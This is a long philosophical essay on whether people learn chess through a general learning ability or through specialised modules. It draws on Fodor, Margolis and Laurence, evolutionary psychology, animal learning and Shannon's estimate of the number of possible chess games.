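# Does learning chess require a general learning ability?

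## What is a general learning ability, and what is the alternative?

Chess took shape in India around the sixth century, and fifteen centuries are far too few for natural selection to have produced a part of the mind for playing it. People must therefore learn chess using mental mechanisms they already had for other reasons. On one view, these include a general learning ability, which is a single mechanism that can learn chess, cookery or contract law. The alternative view is that people can learn chess without a general learning ability, by combining mechanisms that evolved for narrower jobs, such as keeping track of objects in space or working out what other people intend.

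Cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind have argued over this for decades, and a fair amount of the argument is about what "general" and "module" mean.

### Domains

A domain is a subject matter that a mental mechanism deals with, such as faces, language or chess. In *Making sense of domain specificity*, the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2023) add that a domain is always a subject matter seen in a certain way. If every animal with a heart also had kidneys, a mechanism for recognising creatures with hearts would still have a different domain from one for recognising creatures with kidneys, even though both would pick out the same animals. A carved knight can likewise belong to the domains of physical objects, artefacts and chess, and a mechanism that registers it only as a small wooden object is not yet dealing with chess.

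Theorists have given different accounts of what makes a mechanism domain-specific. The philosopher Peter Carruthers looks at the input, so a mechanism that only speech switches on is a language mechanism. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby look at the processing. They proposed a mechanism for catching cheats in social exchange, whose inputs could concern money, a school place or the use of a car, but whose procedures are suited only to judging whether somebody is entitled to a benefit. Margolis and Laurence add the output, which they think others have neglected. If a learning mechanism only ever produces representations of faces, it is a face mechanism, and one can know this without knowing how it works inside. In their account, any of the three is enough to make a mechanism domain-specific, though the textbook examples have all of them. The linguist Noam Chomsky's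 proposed language faculty, an inborn mechanism for acquiring grammar, responds only to linguistic expressions, processes them by principles peculiar to language and produces only grammars, so it could not learn the rules of chess.

A general learner, in the sense at issue here, is a single mechanism that learns across many distinct domains. A mechanism might use a statistical procedure that would work equally well on any material and still be domain-specific, because the brain's wiring gives it only faces as input. Margolis and Laurence discuss this case. They allow a secondary sense in which a type of processing can be general, but they distinguish it from the generality of a mechanism. Finding that people learn chess patterns, faces and the sounds of a language by the same kind of statistics would therefore not show that they have a general learner. One mechanism could be learning all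 three, or separate mechanisms could each be using the same procedure on a single subject.

Margolis and Laurence distinguish between many distinct domains and one very large domain. How general a mechanism is depends on how many domains it has and how unlike one another they are, not on how many things it covers. A mechanism that deals only with the natural numbers is as specialised as a mechanism can be, even though there are infinitely many of them. A mechanism for concepts of physical objects covers far more things than a mechanism for concepts of tools, but the two are equally domain-specific because each has one domain.

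A mechanism with one very broad domain is easily mistaken for a general one, as theories of number show. Some psychologists think that children start out with a vague sense of magnitude that lumps together number, length and duration, and some have taken proposals of this kind to vindicate general learning. By Margolis and Laurence's count, a mechanism that cannot tell number from length has a single domain, magnitude, and so is not general. Likewise, a mechanism that treated chessboards, kitchens and coastlines alike, as arrangements of things in space, would have only one domain, though an enormous one. A general learner would learn to deal with tools as tools, numbers as numbers and chess as chess. It could not tell these apart at the outset, but it would count as general because it accepted material from all of them and its processing favoured none. Margolis and Laurence leave open whether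 to treat generality as a matter of degree or to set a threshold somewhere above "just a few" domains. The choice makes little difference to the dispute over chess.

A mechanism can also apply to many subjects while performing only one function. For example, a mechanism that only applied the inference rule modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q") could do so in physics or in literary criticism. Margolis and Laurence call such a mechanism functionally specific and domain-general. In many models, working memory, the store that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, is also functionally specific and domain-general. So a component of the mind can serve every subject without being a general *learner*, because it may only store information or only draw inferences.

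The evolutionary psychologists Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), deny that any natural line separates specific mechanisms from general ones. They define domains by the formal properties of inputs, roughly their format, because, they argue, brain systems cannot select inputs by meaning. Modus ponens is then domain-specific, since it accepts only statements of the if–then form. So is every other mechanism, since each has some requirement that its inputs must meet. This position is consistent, but it would settle the question about chess by definition, because a mechanism that could learn any subject would still count as specialised if its inputs had to be in some format. Margolis and Laurence's usage leaves the question open to evidence, which seems reason enough to prefer it.

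### The skill, and whatever acquired it

Whether a skill is domain-specific is a separate question from whether the mechanism that acquired it is. A grandmaster's skill concerns chess and very little else, but this doesn't show that a specialised mechanism acquired it. Nor does the fact that the skill is learned show that the skill itself isn't specialised.

Margolis and Laurence write that chess expertise, once acquired, "clearly does seem to be directed at a single content domain", and that the long practice behind it doesn't change this. When a reviewer suggested that learned expertise and inborn faculties might involve two types of domain specificity, they answered that there is one type, which can accompany either innate or learned abilities. A domain could even be something as minor as shaking hands.

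They caution, however, that expertise can be specific to chess without a dedicated mechanism producing it, since general mechanisms might produce it using knowledge of chess. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Fodor (1983) used chess to make this point about memory. Top players remember the positions of pieces better than they remember other sorts of things. Fodor thought it wrong to infer a special memory for chess, because the advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense. Players remember meaningful positions well because they understand them, and people in general remember what they understand.

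The question about acquisition is harder, partly because learning builds on earlier learning. Someone who takes up chess at thirty can already read, count and play other games, and may have useful study habits. If some of these help them learn chess, then the most immediate mechanisms behind that learning were themselves learned, and we still have to explain how. Margolis and Laurence advise tracing the chain back until it reaches something innate.

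Here, a trait is innate if people do not acquire it by learning. It may need something in the environment to trigger it, and it may appear long after birth, as puberty does. Even people who think learning is general must accept that something is innate, because whatever does the first learning cannot itself be learned. According to Margolis and Laurence, the old dispute between empiricists and rationalists is about what is innate. Empiricists think the list is short and consists mainly of sensory and motor representations and a few general learning mechanisms. Rationalists generally accept those and add much more, including innate mechanisms for particular domains.

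That last point narrows the dispute over chess considerably. An ordinary rationalist can believe in special faculties for language and number and still hold that people learn chess through a general learning ability. Only someone who holds that specialised mechanisms do *all* the learning needs another explanation of how people learn chess.

Such a person also has the problem that no innate resource closely fits chess. Margolis and Laurence discuss how closely the domain of an innate resource aligns with the domain that somebody is learning. If children are born with a rough sense of numerical quantity, that sense aligns well, though imperfectly, with the natural numbers, so it might give them a start in learning those numbers. The innate resources a beginner brings to chess must be about something else, whether space, objects, other people's plans or some mixture of these.

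### What people mean by a module

People who reject a general learning ability usually speak of modules instead. In the broadest sense, a module is a distinct and specialised component of the mind, but the encyclopedia survey *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of the term.

Fodor's account is the most influential. He revived faculty psychology, an old tradition that explained behaviour by the interaction of distinct mental powers, and began by asking how to divide the mind. Horizontal faculties, such as memory, judgement and attention, each serve every topic, so the same faculty of judgement tells a tort from a misdemeanour and a good painting from a bad one. Vertical faculties are divided by subject matter. Franz Joseph Gall, now remembered mainly for phrenology, proposed this kind of division around 1800. He denied that there is any such thing as memory in general,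 and held that the aptitudes for music and mathematics each have their own memory and judgement. In these terms, a general learner would be a horizontal faculty, and Fodor's modules are a kind of vertical faculty.

Fodor associated modules with nine features. In the order that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives, with its glosses shortened, they are:

1. Domain specificity.
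2. Mandatory operation. People who know English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise, however hard they try.
3. Limited central accessibility. A listener is aware of what a sentence means, but not of the steps by which the mind worked it out.
4. Speed, which for Fodor meant about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation.
6. Shallow outputs. A visual module might deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton".
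7. Fixed neural architecture.
8. Characteristic breakdowns. Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to recognise faces and leave the rest of the mind largely intact.
9. A characteristic pace and sequence of development, as when children in all cultures produce single words at about twelve months and complex grammar at about twenty-four. Fodor took this as a mark of innateness.

Encapsulation matters most. A mechanism is encapsulated if, while processing, it cannot use most of the information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard demonstration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after a person has measured them and learned that they are equal, so the visual system apparently has no access to that belief. Encapsulation is easily confused with domain specificity. In Barrett and Kurzban's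 image of a pipe, domain specificity restricts what may enter the pipe, while encapsulation prevents anything outside from interfering with what happens inside.

Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of the features "to some interesting extent". He did not intend the list as a definition, and a system can have some of the features and lack others. Chess skill, for instance, has the first feature but lacks the ninth, since people take up the game at any age or never do.

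Chomsky uses the word "module" differently. On the usual reading, a Chomskyan module is a body of innate information about some domain, and the language faculty is above all a set of facts about possible human languages that a child in some sense already grasps. Fodor's modules are mechanisms, and he used memory to illustrate the difference. People can repeat back only about seven unrelated items after hearing them once. That limit comes from the memory mechanism rather than from an innate belief that one ought to remember seven things and forget the rest. Samuels notes that others read Chomsky more abstractly, as describing what a capacity is without yet specifying the mechanisms or stored information behind it.

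For evolutionary psychologists, a module is a mechanism with an evolved function. They think the mind is made up mainly of adaptations, which are traits that natural selection produced because they solved some problem affecting our ancestors' survival or reproduction. Not every heritable trait is an adaptation. Fodor notes that the ability to play baseball really well may run in families, but this would be no reason to think that baseball has its own evolutionary history. Likewise, a family of gifted chess players would not show that chess ability is an adaptation.

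Modules in this sense don't need most of Fodor's features. Barrett and Kurzban use internet search engines, which do a specialised job but can access the entire internet, to illustrate how a module might work without encapsulation. They also don't require a module to be "hardwired" in the genes. They allow that practice at chess might shape new modules as a person develops, and that, more simply, chess might recruit old ones.

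On this looser notion, a general learner could also be a module. Suppose natural selection favoured a mechanism because it let our ancestors learn about anything. Its evolved function would be learning, so it would be a module on the bare definition. Barrett and Kurzban would answer that functional specialisation always brings domain specificity with it, but they use "domain" in a very broad sense. It is safer to ask whether any single mechanism learns across many distinct domains, and to leave open whether to call it a module.

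### How much of the mind is modular?

Samuels sorts the answers into three groups. Views at one end posit few modules or none. The extreme versions, such as the mind as a single undifferentiated network, are closer to caricatures than serious hypotheses. In a more plausible version, newborns have some perceptual systems and a handful of general learning mechanisms, and experience builds the rest. On this view, chess poses no special problem, because people learn it with the same general mechanisms they use to learn other things.

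Fodor held a middle position, in which modules handle perception, language and the control of movement, while non-modular central systems handle reasoning and decision-making. The main argument for non-modular central systems is that when people settle what to believe, anything they know may in principle bear on anything else. In Fodor's example, botany could constrain astronomy if somebody saw the connection. An encapsulated mechanism could not use such connections. On this view, the central systems deliberate over a chess move. But Fodor did not supply an account of a general learning ability. The fact that central thought can range over every subject does little to explain how a person acquires a new skill, and Fodor saw little use for the idea that mental structures are learned at all.

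Massive modularity, at the far end, is the view that the mind consists largely or wholly of modules, including those for reasoning. Cosmides and Tooby have written of "hundreds or thousands" of dedicated computers. Their evolutionary argument depends on the claim that specialized mechanisms outperform general ones at the problems our ancestors faced. As Barrett and Kurzban acknowledge, some defenders accept a few non-modular processes, while others, including the anthropologist Dan Sperber, have argued that the mind is entirely modular. If chess does require a general learning ability, that would seriously weaken the second position but do little, if any, damage to the first.

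The psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that defenders and critics of massive modularity mostly do not disagree, because defenders use "module" to mean functional specialisation and critics use it to mean encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 reply by Egeland, who points out that most defenders take modules to be domain-specific as well as functionally specialised, and that a number of critics object to exactly that. Egeland seems to be right that whether the mind is made up of domain-specific mechanisms is a real question, which would remain even if both sides agreed on what "module" means.

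### What a named ability explains

Saying that people can learn chess because they have a general learning ability may not explain anything. The physician Galen complained in antiquity that writers call a mental cause a "faculty" when they do not know what it is. Leibniz made the related complaint that explaining perception by a faculty of perception only describes the same fact twice. People now usually make this charge by citing Molière's joke about a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

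Fodor thought the charge was silly as an objection to faculties as such. There is nothing wrong with identifying a cause by its effects, provided that one then goes on to find out more about it. A list of faculties also differs from a list of capacities. People can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on without end, but presumably one mechanism lies behind all of these sums. To posit a mechanism is to claim that one thing in the head causes various performances, and that claim can be false. Two people can agree completely about what human beings can do and disagree about how many mechanisms do it. Fodor did object to postulating a separate faculty for each thing people can do and leaving it there. Samuels makes the same point, noting that people can play chess, balance chequebooks and book flights online, but no faculty psychologist would posit a faculty for each.

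"General learning ability" is a respectable hypothesis if it means that a single mechanism is behind the learning of chess, cookery and law, rather than the empty claim that people can learn all three, which nobody disputes. The hypothesis therefore needs a description of what the mechanism takes in, what it does with that input, and what it produces.

The associationists, from David Hume to the behaviourists, proposed a specific general learning mechanism. It had elements (ideas for some, reflexes for others), a single relation of association between them, and laws for when associations form, chiefly when things repeatedly occur close together in space and time. Fodor objected that such a mechanism can only build chains in the mind that mirror regular sequences in the world, whereas minds contain much more elaborate structures. Later theorists borrowed from computer science and could build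 structures of any complexity from simple operations. But in Fodor's view, as of 1983, they no longer had a theory of learning, because showing that simple parts could make up a structure does not show how experience would put them together. Margolis and Laurence's examples of general mechanisms now include Bayesian learners, which revise the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, and general-purpose deep learning networks. Both have explicit procedures for learning.

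Saying that "specialised mechanisms" learn chess is no more informative than saying that a general one does. Anyone who thinks that a mechanism for space and a mechanism for other people's intentions learn the game together must explain what each contributes when a beginner learns that knights may jump over other pieces and bishops may not. They must also explain how the two mechanisms then produce a single move.

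## How does the argument from chess run?

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People learn to play chess.
2. Chess is too recent, and for most of its history was too local, for natural selection to have built a mechanism for learning it.
3. Whatever people learn, they learn by means of some mental mechanism.
4. A mechanism that learns chess without being specialised for chess must be domain-general.
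5. Therefore, people have a general learner.

Writers seldom spell out the argument in this much detail. More often, they use chess as an example of what a general mind can do. For instance, Buller and Hardcastle (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Meet Developmental Neurobiology*, describe the once common view that people learn everything from language to chess and cycling with a few all-purpose procedures. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see which of them someone could reject.

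### Testing the premises

Nobody should reject premise 1, because it requires only that some people learn some chess, even if they don't play well. A child who knows how the pieces move, and who has stopped leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, has learned some chess.

The history of the game supports premise 2. The earliest known form of chess is the Indian game of chaturanga. The Persians took it up, the Arabs learned it from them, and it had reached Europe by around the year 1000. The game was slower then, because the piece that became the queen could move only one square diagonally, and the piece that became the bishop jumped exactly two. European players gave both pieces their present long-range moves in the late fifteenth century. Much of what a beginner learns today is therefore a little over twenty generations old, and hardly any of it is more than sixty generations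 old.

In sixty generations, natural selection can make a useful gene variant noticeably more common. Building a new mental mechanism is much harder, because a complex mechanism needs many genes that are useful only together. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) illustrates the difficulty in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* with an eye that needs five independent genes. If each gene has a frequency of 20 per cent, only one person in 3,125 has all five, so selection almost never has a complete eye to act on. Complex organs have to evolve in steps, and each part must be useful and common before the next can build on it. For selection to produce a mechanism for chess, chess players would also have had to leave more children than other people. For most of the game's history, most of humanity had never seen a chessboard, yet children from populations with no tradition of chess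 still learn it.

Premise 2 allows for a chess mechanism that a person develops through practice during their lifetime, but then some other mechanism must build it.

Premise 3 is nearly trivial, and it is harmless as long as "some mechanism" doesn't come to mean "one mechanism" later in the argument. People digest a meal with several organs, and they might learn chess with several mechanisms. If they do, premise 4 has to cover groups of mechanisms as well as single ones, which makes it harder to defend.

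The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. A mechanism that isn't specialised for chess might still be specialised for something else. The premise can look like a truism because such a mechanism is obviously not a chess mechanism, but that doesn't make it general. Screwdrivers, for example, open paint tins well enough, though nobody designs them for that, and they are still not all-purpose tools.

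Sperber distinguishes a mental mechanism's proper domain, which is what it evolved to process, from its actual domain, which is whatever it processes today. Chess could fall within the actual domain of a mechanism that evolved to process something much older. Barrett and Kurzban use the distinction against the argument from novelty. They suggest that people may play chess with systems that evolved for strategic dealings with other people, much as they may drive with systems that evolved for avoiding collisions. They are answering the psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald, who think that people need domain-general mechanisms to solve novel problems. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* (2003) also defends that view.

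Barrett and Kurzban point out that novelty by itself proves little. Ordinary mechanisms for recognising faces and objects can deal with a face someone has never seen before, and with forks and aeroplanes, which were once new to everybody. Those mechanisms evolved to handle kinds of things, so a new instance of an old kind poses no problem. Chess is much less clearly a new instance of an old kind than a fork is. Barrett and Kurzban expect this objection and reply that modules can also combine in new ways.

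They offer a coherent alternative, which is enough to show that premise 4 is not a logical truth, though they don't show that chess players' minds work this way. The conclusion of the numbered argument follows from its premises, but someone who doubts that conclusion has no reason yet to grant premise 4.

### From proof to best explanation

A defender of the argument can give up on proof and say instead that a general learner is the best explanation of the fact that people learn chess. Doctors reason in this way from symptoms to a diagnosis. The strength of the argument then depends on how well the rival explanation does, and Bayes' theorem shows how. Let G be the hypothesis that people have a general learner, S the hypothesis that specialised mechanisms do all the learning, and C the fact that people learn chess. Then:

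P(G | C) / P(S | C) = [P(C | G) / P(C | S)] × [P(G) / P(S)]

The left-hand side gives the odds of a general learner after taking chess into account, and the last term gives the odds before. The middle term measures how much more likely it is that people could learn chess if G is true than if S is true.

Suppose a general learner would make it almost certain that people could learn chess. If specialised mechanisms would have managed it with a probability of 0.9, the fact that people can learn chess multiplies the odds that they have a general learner by only about 1.1. If that probability is 0.01, it multiplies the odds by about 100. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can supply real ones. But for chess to be strong evidence, the defender has to go through the specialised mechanisms that people plausibly have and find something in the game that those mechanisms couldn't learn,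 alone or together.

The defender also has to describe the general learner in some detail. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that there is no mature formal theory of generality. Informally, a more general intelligence can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but the supplement offers no way to measure that range. A detailed theory might predict which parts of the game beginners find hard, or how fast they improve. If those predictions were correct, they would be much stronger evidence for a general learner than the mere fact that people learn chess.

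### How good a test is chess?

Chess has some advantages as a test. Its rules are arbitrary. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, and nothing a beginner knows about horses or how objects move would lead them to expect this. Parts of the game resemble older activities such as chasing and guarding, but our ancestors did nothing like the whole game. Everyone also starts from zero, which isn't true of language or of dealing with other people.

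Researchers can also measure skill at chess unusually well. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most chess federations now use in some version. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers yields a prediction. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

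Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of about 0.76, and one who is 400 points ahead about 0.91. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant, often 20. With K at 20, a player rated 1600 gains about 15 points by beating a player rated 1800 and loses about 5 by losing. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, among other things, and a player at that level would expect to score about 997 points in 1,000 games against a player rated 1500.

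A chess rating is based on results against other rated players, so it doesn't show how a player thinks, and it can drift if the other players change. Still, it is a better measure of skill than any available for cookery or law, because researchers can track a player's rating over decades and compare it with hours of practice or starting age.

In other ways chess is a poor test. Beginners usually have the rules explained to them, so the first lesson draws heavily on language and on the ability to learn from a teacher, and a believer in modules can treat both as specialised abilities. The years of practice that follow are better evidence, but few people reach mastery, and those who do may be unusual in talent as well as in training. A general learning ability is supposed to be something everyone has, so the progress of average club players probably matters more to the argument than the achievements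 of grandmasters.

A more serious problem is that people designed chess for other people. They kept the versions they enjoyed and changed the rest, for example by letting the queen and bishop move farther. The board fits easily within a player's field of view, there are only six kinds of piece, and the pieces represent an army protecting its king. People who design a game for human players will tend to fit it to whatever mental mechanisms those players have, even without meaning to. People's ability to learn chess may therefore show how well the game suits the mind, but little about how much else the mind could learn. A fairer test would be a game that nobody designed for people, with random rules and a seven-dimensional board.

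Reading is several thousand years old and far more people master it than master chess, but it builds on speech. Driving, though barely more than a century old, has much in common with moving through a crowd. Mathematics is probably further than chess from anything our ancestors did, but it has no equivalent of the Elo rating to measure skill.

### Wallace's puzzle

The puzzle behind the argument predates cognitive science. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, used the puzzle against his own theory in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He held strictly that selection gives a creature only what is useful to it at the time. On his figures, if an ape's brain counts as 10, the brains of the peoples he called savages averaged 26 and those of "civilized" people 32. Yet he believed that foragers needed little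 more intelligence than animals do, while civilized people needed foresight and complicated reasoning for their law, their science and even their games, "such as chess". Foragers therefore seemed to him to have "an organ that seems prepared in advance". Since selection cannot prepare for the future, he concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse.

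In *The brain's versatile toolbox*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) restated the puzzle without the contempt for foragers. According to Pinker, the human brain reached its modern size and form between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, long before farming or writing. Our foraging ancestors "had no occasion to learn astrophysics or to play chess", and doing so would not have led them to have more babies. The puzzle is how they came to have brains that can do both.

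Part of the answer is that Wallace was badly wrong about how foragers live. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how Yanomamö hunters catch armadillos. They find an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance, fan smoke into it from burning termite nests, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and put their ears to the ground to hear where the animal is. Once, after digging had failed several times, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. Hunting like this helps explain why foragers needed large brains, but not why brains that evolved for such tasks can also learn chess.

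Pinker accepts that people learn chess and that natural selection never prepared them for it, but he rejects the inference that they must have a general learner. He says people apply old intuitions about space, objects, tools and minds to new material. He also thinks the puzzle is smaller than it looks, because people don't take readily to abstract reasoning and have done little of it in most times and places.

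### One skill or many

Even if no specialised mechanism or combination of them could learn chess, it wouldn't quite follow that people have a general learning ability. Chess alone could show at most that they have some mechanism whose range includes chess. To show that the range is wide, one has to look at what else people learn.

Yudkowsky points out that humans learn a far wider range of tasks that their ancestors never faced than chimpanzees do. He thinks that no number of domain-specific modules could account for this range because of combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply until there are too many to search. Evolutionary psychologists usually cite combinatorial explosion against a general mechanism, which they think would have too many possibilities to consider. Yudkowsky seems to think that a list of modules would have the same problem. Evolution can add modules only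 for problems that recur over many generations, whereas the tasks that people might face multiply with every new tool and institution.

The article *General intelligence* argues from the same comparison with chimpanzees. People are better than other primates at building ships, working metal and fighting with swords, though they have no instinct for any of these. It would be a strange coincidence for people to be better at all three if the skills had nothing in common. Presumably they require some of the same mental work, such as controlling a movement while correcting errors in it, and getting better at that work would have improved all three skills together. This shared work may be hard to notice because ships and swords look so different.

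This argument is stronger than the argument from chess alone, because a defender of specialised mechanisms has to explain how people learn every skill. An explanation based on borrowed mechanisms may be plausible for chess but implausible for organic chemistry. If specialised mechanisms had a 90 per cent chance of being able to learn any given new skill, their chance of being able to learn all of fifty unrelated skills would be 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent.

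The real case is less lopsided than that, because skills are related. A mechanism for spatial relations that helps with chess will also help with geometry and map-reading. Modules can also work in combination, and thirty modules allow more than a billion combinations, so a modest number might cover an enormous range of tasks. But something would have to assemble the right combination for each task, and it might have to be rather general itself. The list of skills is also a biased sample. It contains only what people have managed to learn, since a craft or game that nobody could learn would never have caught on. Nearly every other example, like chess, may therefore suit human minds because human minds shaped it.

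Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people call human intelligence general only because they have defined generality by what humans can do. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by a computer's standards. Yann LeCun, a co-author, said on a podcast in 2025 that humans "suck" at the game because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argued that the brain could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all with brains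 that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They are surely right about that, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks people can learn everything, but a general learner doesn't have to. Losing to computers isn't evidence against a general learning ability either. If people play badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory, that lack of capacity would handicap a general learner as much as a specialised one.

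The range of human skills may not be evidence of a single learner, however. Yudkowsky rejects the search for one essence of intelligence and describes intelligence as many interdependent subsystems, some specialised for jobs inside the mind rather than for some part of the outside world. A hunter needs a heart to run down prey, but the heart's job is to supply the body with oxygen, whatever the body is doing. Memory and the ability to form categories might likewise serve every subject without either being a general learner.

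## Could a general learner work, and could it have evolved?

In the Bayesian version of the argument, the conclusion depends partly on how likely a general learner seemed before anyone considered chess. Many evolutionary psychologists put the odds close to zero. They think a general learner would not work, or would work so badly that natural selection would have favoured almost anything else. If the odds start at one in a million, evidence that multiplies them by 100 still leaves them at one in ten thousand.

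### The case against general learners

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that general mechanisms alone could not make an animal flexible in a useful way. Useful flexibility means doing what suits the circumstances, which requires machinery that sets a goal and works out which response is likely to achieve it. They reject the common idea that a mind is more flexible the less evolution has built into it. A lump of clay can take any shape, but that kind of flexibility would be no use to an animal, because nearly everything an animal could do over the next few days would kill it.

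One reason is that a learner has to tell success from failure, and no single standard of success fits every problem. A good judgement of depth is accurate, a good meal is nutritious, and a good mate is, among other things, not a close relative. All of these help to pass on genes, but nobody can observe a decision's effect on later generations when making it. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) quotes an example from Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in which a forager with only a general learning mechanism somehow works out that people must have sex to have children. The forager might then conclude that it is best to have sex at every opportunity, even with siblings, and would have no general rule that marked this as a mistake. Cosmides and Tooby infer that the mind needs at least as many specialised mechanisms as there are recurring problems with distinct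 standards of success.

Another reason is that some useful facts are impossible to learn in one lifetime. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both in terms of reproduction), and r is the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. Since r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, helping a sister pays if she gains more than twice what the helper loses, while a cousin has to gain more than eight times as much. A forager can't see this by looking at a cousin, and never finds out whether last year's help was too much or too little. Selection can still produce roughly the right behaviour, because over many generations families with a tendency to help by about the right amount leave more descendants.

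The third reason is combinatorial explosion. Suppose a person can choose from 100 actions each minute, such as raising an arm or tossing a book. There are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a million after three, and a trillion after six. Nobody could work out the consequences of them all. Learning has the same difficulty, since any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, and a child with no expectations about language could never settle on one. Tooby and Cosmides think that only built-in knowledge can cut the possibilities down, and that a mechanism with a narrower job can contain more of it. For example, a frog can find food with a simple detector for small moving things because insects share features that animals in general do not.

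Tooby and Cosmides relied partly on the record of artificial intelligence up to about 1990, when programmers had to build in a good deal of knowledge before a program could move a few blocks around. They returned to this record in a 1998 reply to critics, *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, where they called general-purpose network models of grammar "quite sharp failures". Later programs have weakened this evidence. Some have taught themselves chess with a procedure that also learns other games, and networks that learn by predicting text now write grammatical sentences without a built-in grammar. These networks need far more text than a child ever hears, so they don't show how children learn to speak, but a mechanism with no built-in grammar evidently need not fail.

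Of the three reasons, only combinatorial explosion clearly applies to someone learning chess. The rules define success, a teacher explains them, and both players know who has won by the end of the game. Chess also does not depend on facts that take many generations to emerge.

Tooby and Cosmides argue against a mind with *only* general mechanisms. They say that a mixed mind would do at least as well, because selection can add a useful general method without removing the specialised ones. In their 1998 reply, they expect to find such a mixture and mention that they have proposed a relatively general mechanism for judging how often things happen. Such a mixture could include a general learner.

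### Learning in animals

In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers accepts that animals and people learn all the time but denies that learning is a single ability. Carruthers thinks one mechanism is as unlikely to do all the learning as one organ is to do the work of both heart and liver. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel's work on animals.

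A desert ant wanders until it finds food and then heads straight home. It can do this because it keeps a running record of its distance and direction from the nest, using the time of day and the position of the sun. The ant is learning, since it acquires new information about where it is, but this calculation would be no help in learning a grammar.

Experimenters showed rats where food was in a rectangular enclosure, disoriented them, and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They did so even when a strong scent or a pattern on one wall distinguished the two corners, though rats readily use such cues at other times. Children under about six do the same in a room with one coloured wall. Both seem to be using a mechanism that responds to the shape of a space and, at least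 while the animal is disoriented, can't use anything else.

Conditioning is a harder case for Carruthers, because psychologists long regarded it as the general learning process. A rat that hears a tone before it gets food comes to expect food when it hears the tone. In the traditional theory, each pairing strengthens an association and each tone without food weakens it. Gallistel pointed to results that don't fit this theory. Making the animal wait longer for the food doesn't slow its learning if the gaps between trials grow in proportion. Adding many trials without food doesn't change how many trials *with* food the animal needs to learn. Gallistel proposed that conditioning depends on a special system for predicting when things will happen, which evolved because it helps animals forage.

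These results are a serious problem for the old theory of association, but they don't show that conditioning is domain-specific. Predicting when something will happen is a single function, and the mechanism could perform it for food or pain, using a tone, a light or a smell. In Margolis and Laurence's terms, it might be functionally specific and domain-general. The ants and rats are better evidence of specialised learning. But evidence that animals have several specialised ways of learning doesn't settle whether people also have a more general one.

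### Counting chess games

At the start of a game of chess, White has 20 legal moves. Each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares, and each of the two knights can move to two squares. Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each. The number of possible sequences is 8,902 after three single moves and 197,281 after four. The number of options tends to rise as the pawns advance and make room for the queen, rooks and bishops.

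In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games. He assumed that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations of a White move and a Black reply, and that a typical game lasts 40 moves for each player. That makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. A machine that examined a billion games a second would need more than 10^100 years to examine them all. Tooby and Cosmides's example gives the same number, since 100 options a minute for an hour make 100^60, or 10^120, sequences.

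Nobody can play chess by blind search, if that means following every possible continuation to the end. The rules of chess determine how many continuations there are, so every player faces the same number, whatever kind of mind the player has. A mechanism that had evolved specifically for chess would also face 10^120 possible games, and it would cope by knowing which moves to ignore. If a player considers only three moves in each position instead of 30, looking four single moves ahead means examining 81 sequences instead of 810,000.

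Natural selection may have supplied such knowledge for spotting predators or choosing food, but it had no opportunity to do so for chess. A mechanism that evolved for another job would start with knowledge useful for chess only to the extent that chess resembles that job. Unless the resemblance is close, it is hard to see how combinatorial explosion could favour specialised mechanisms for learning chess.

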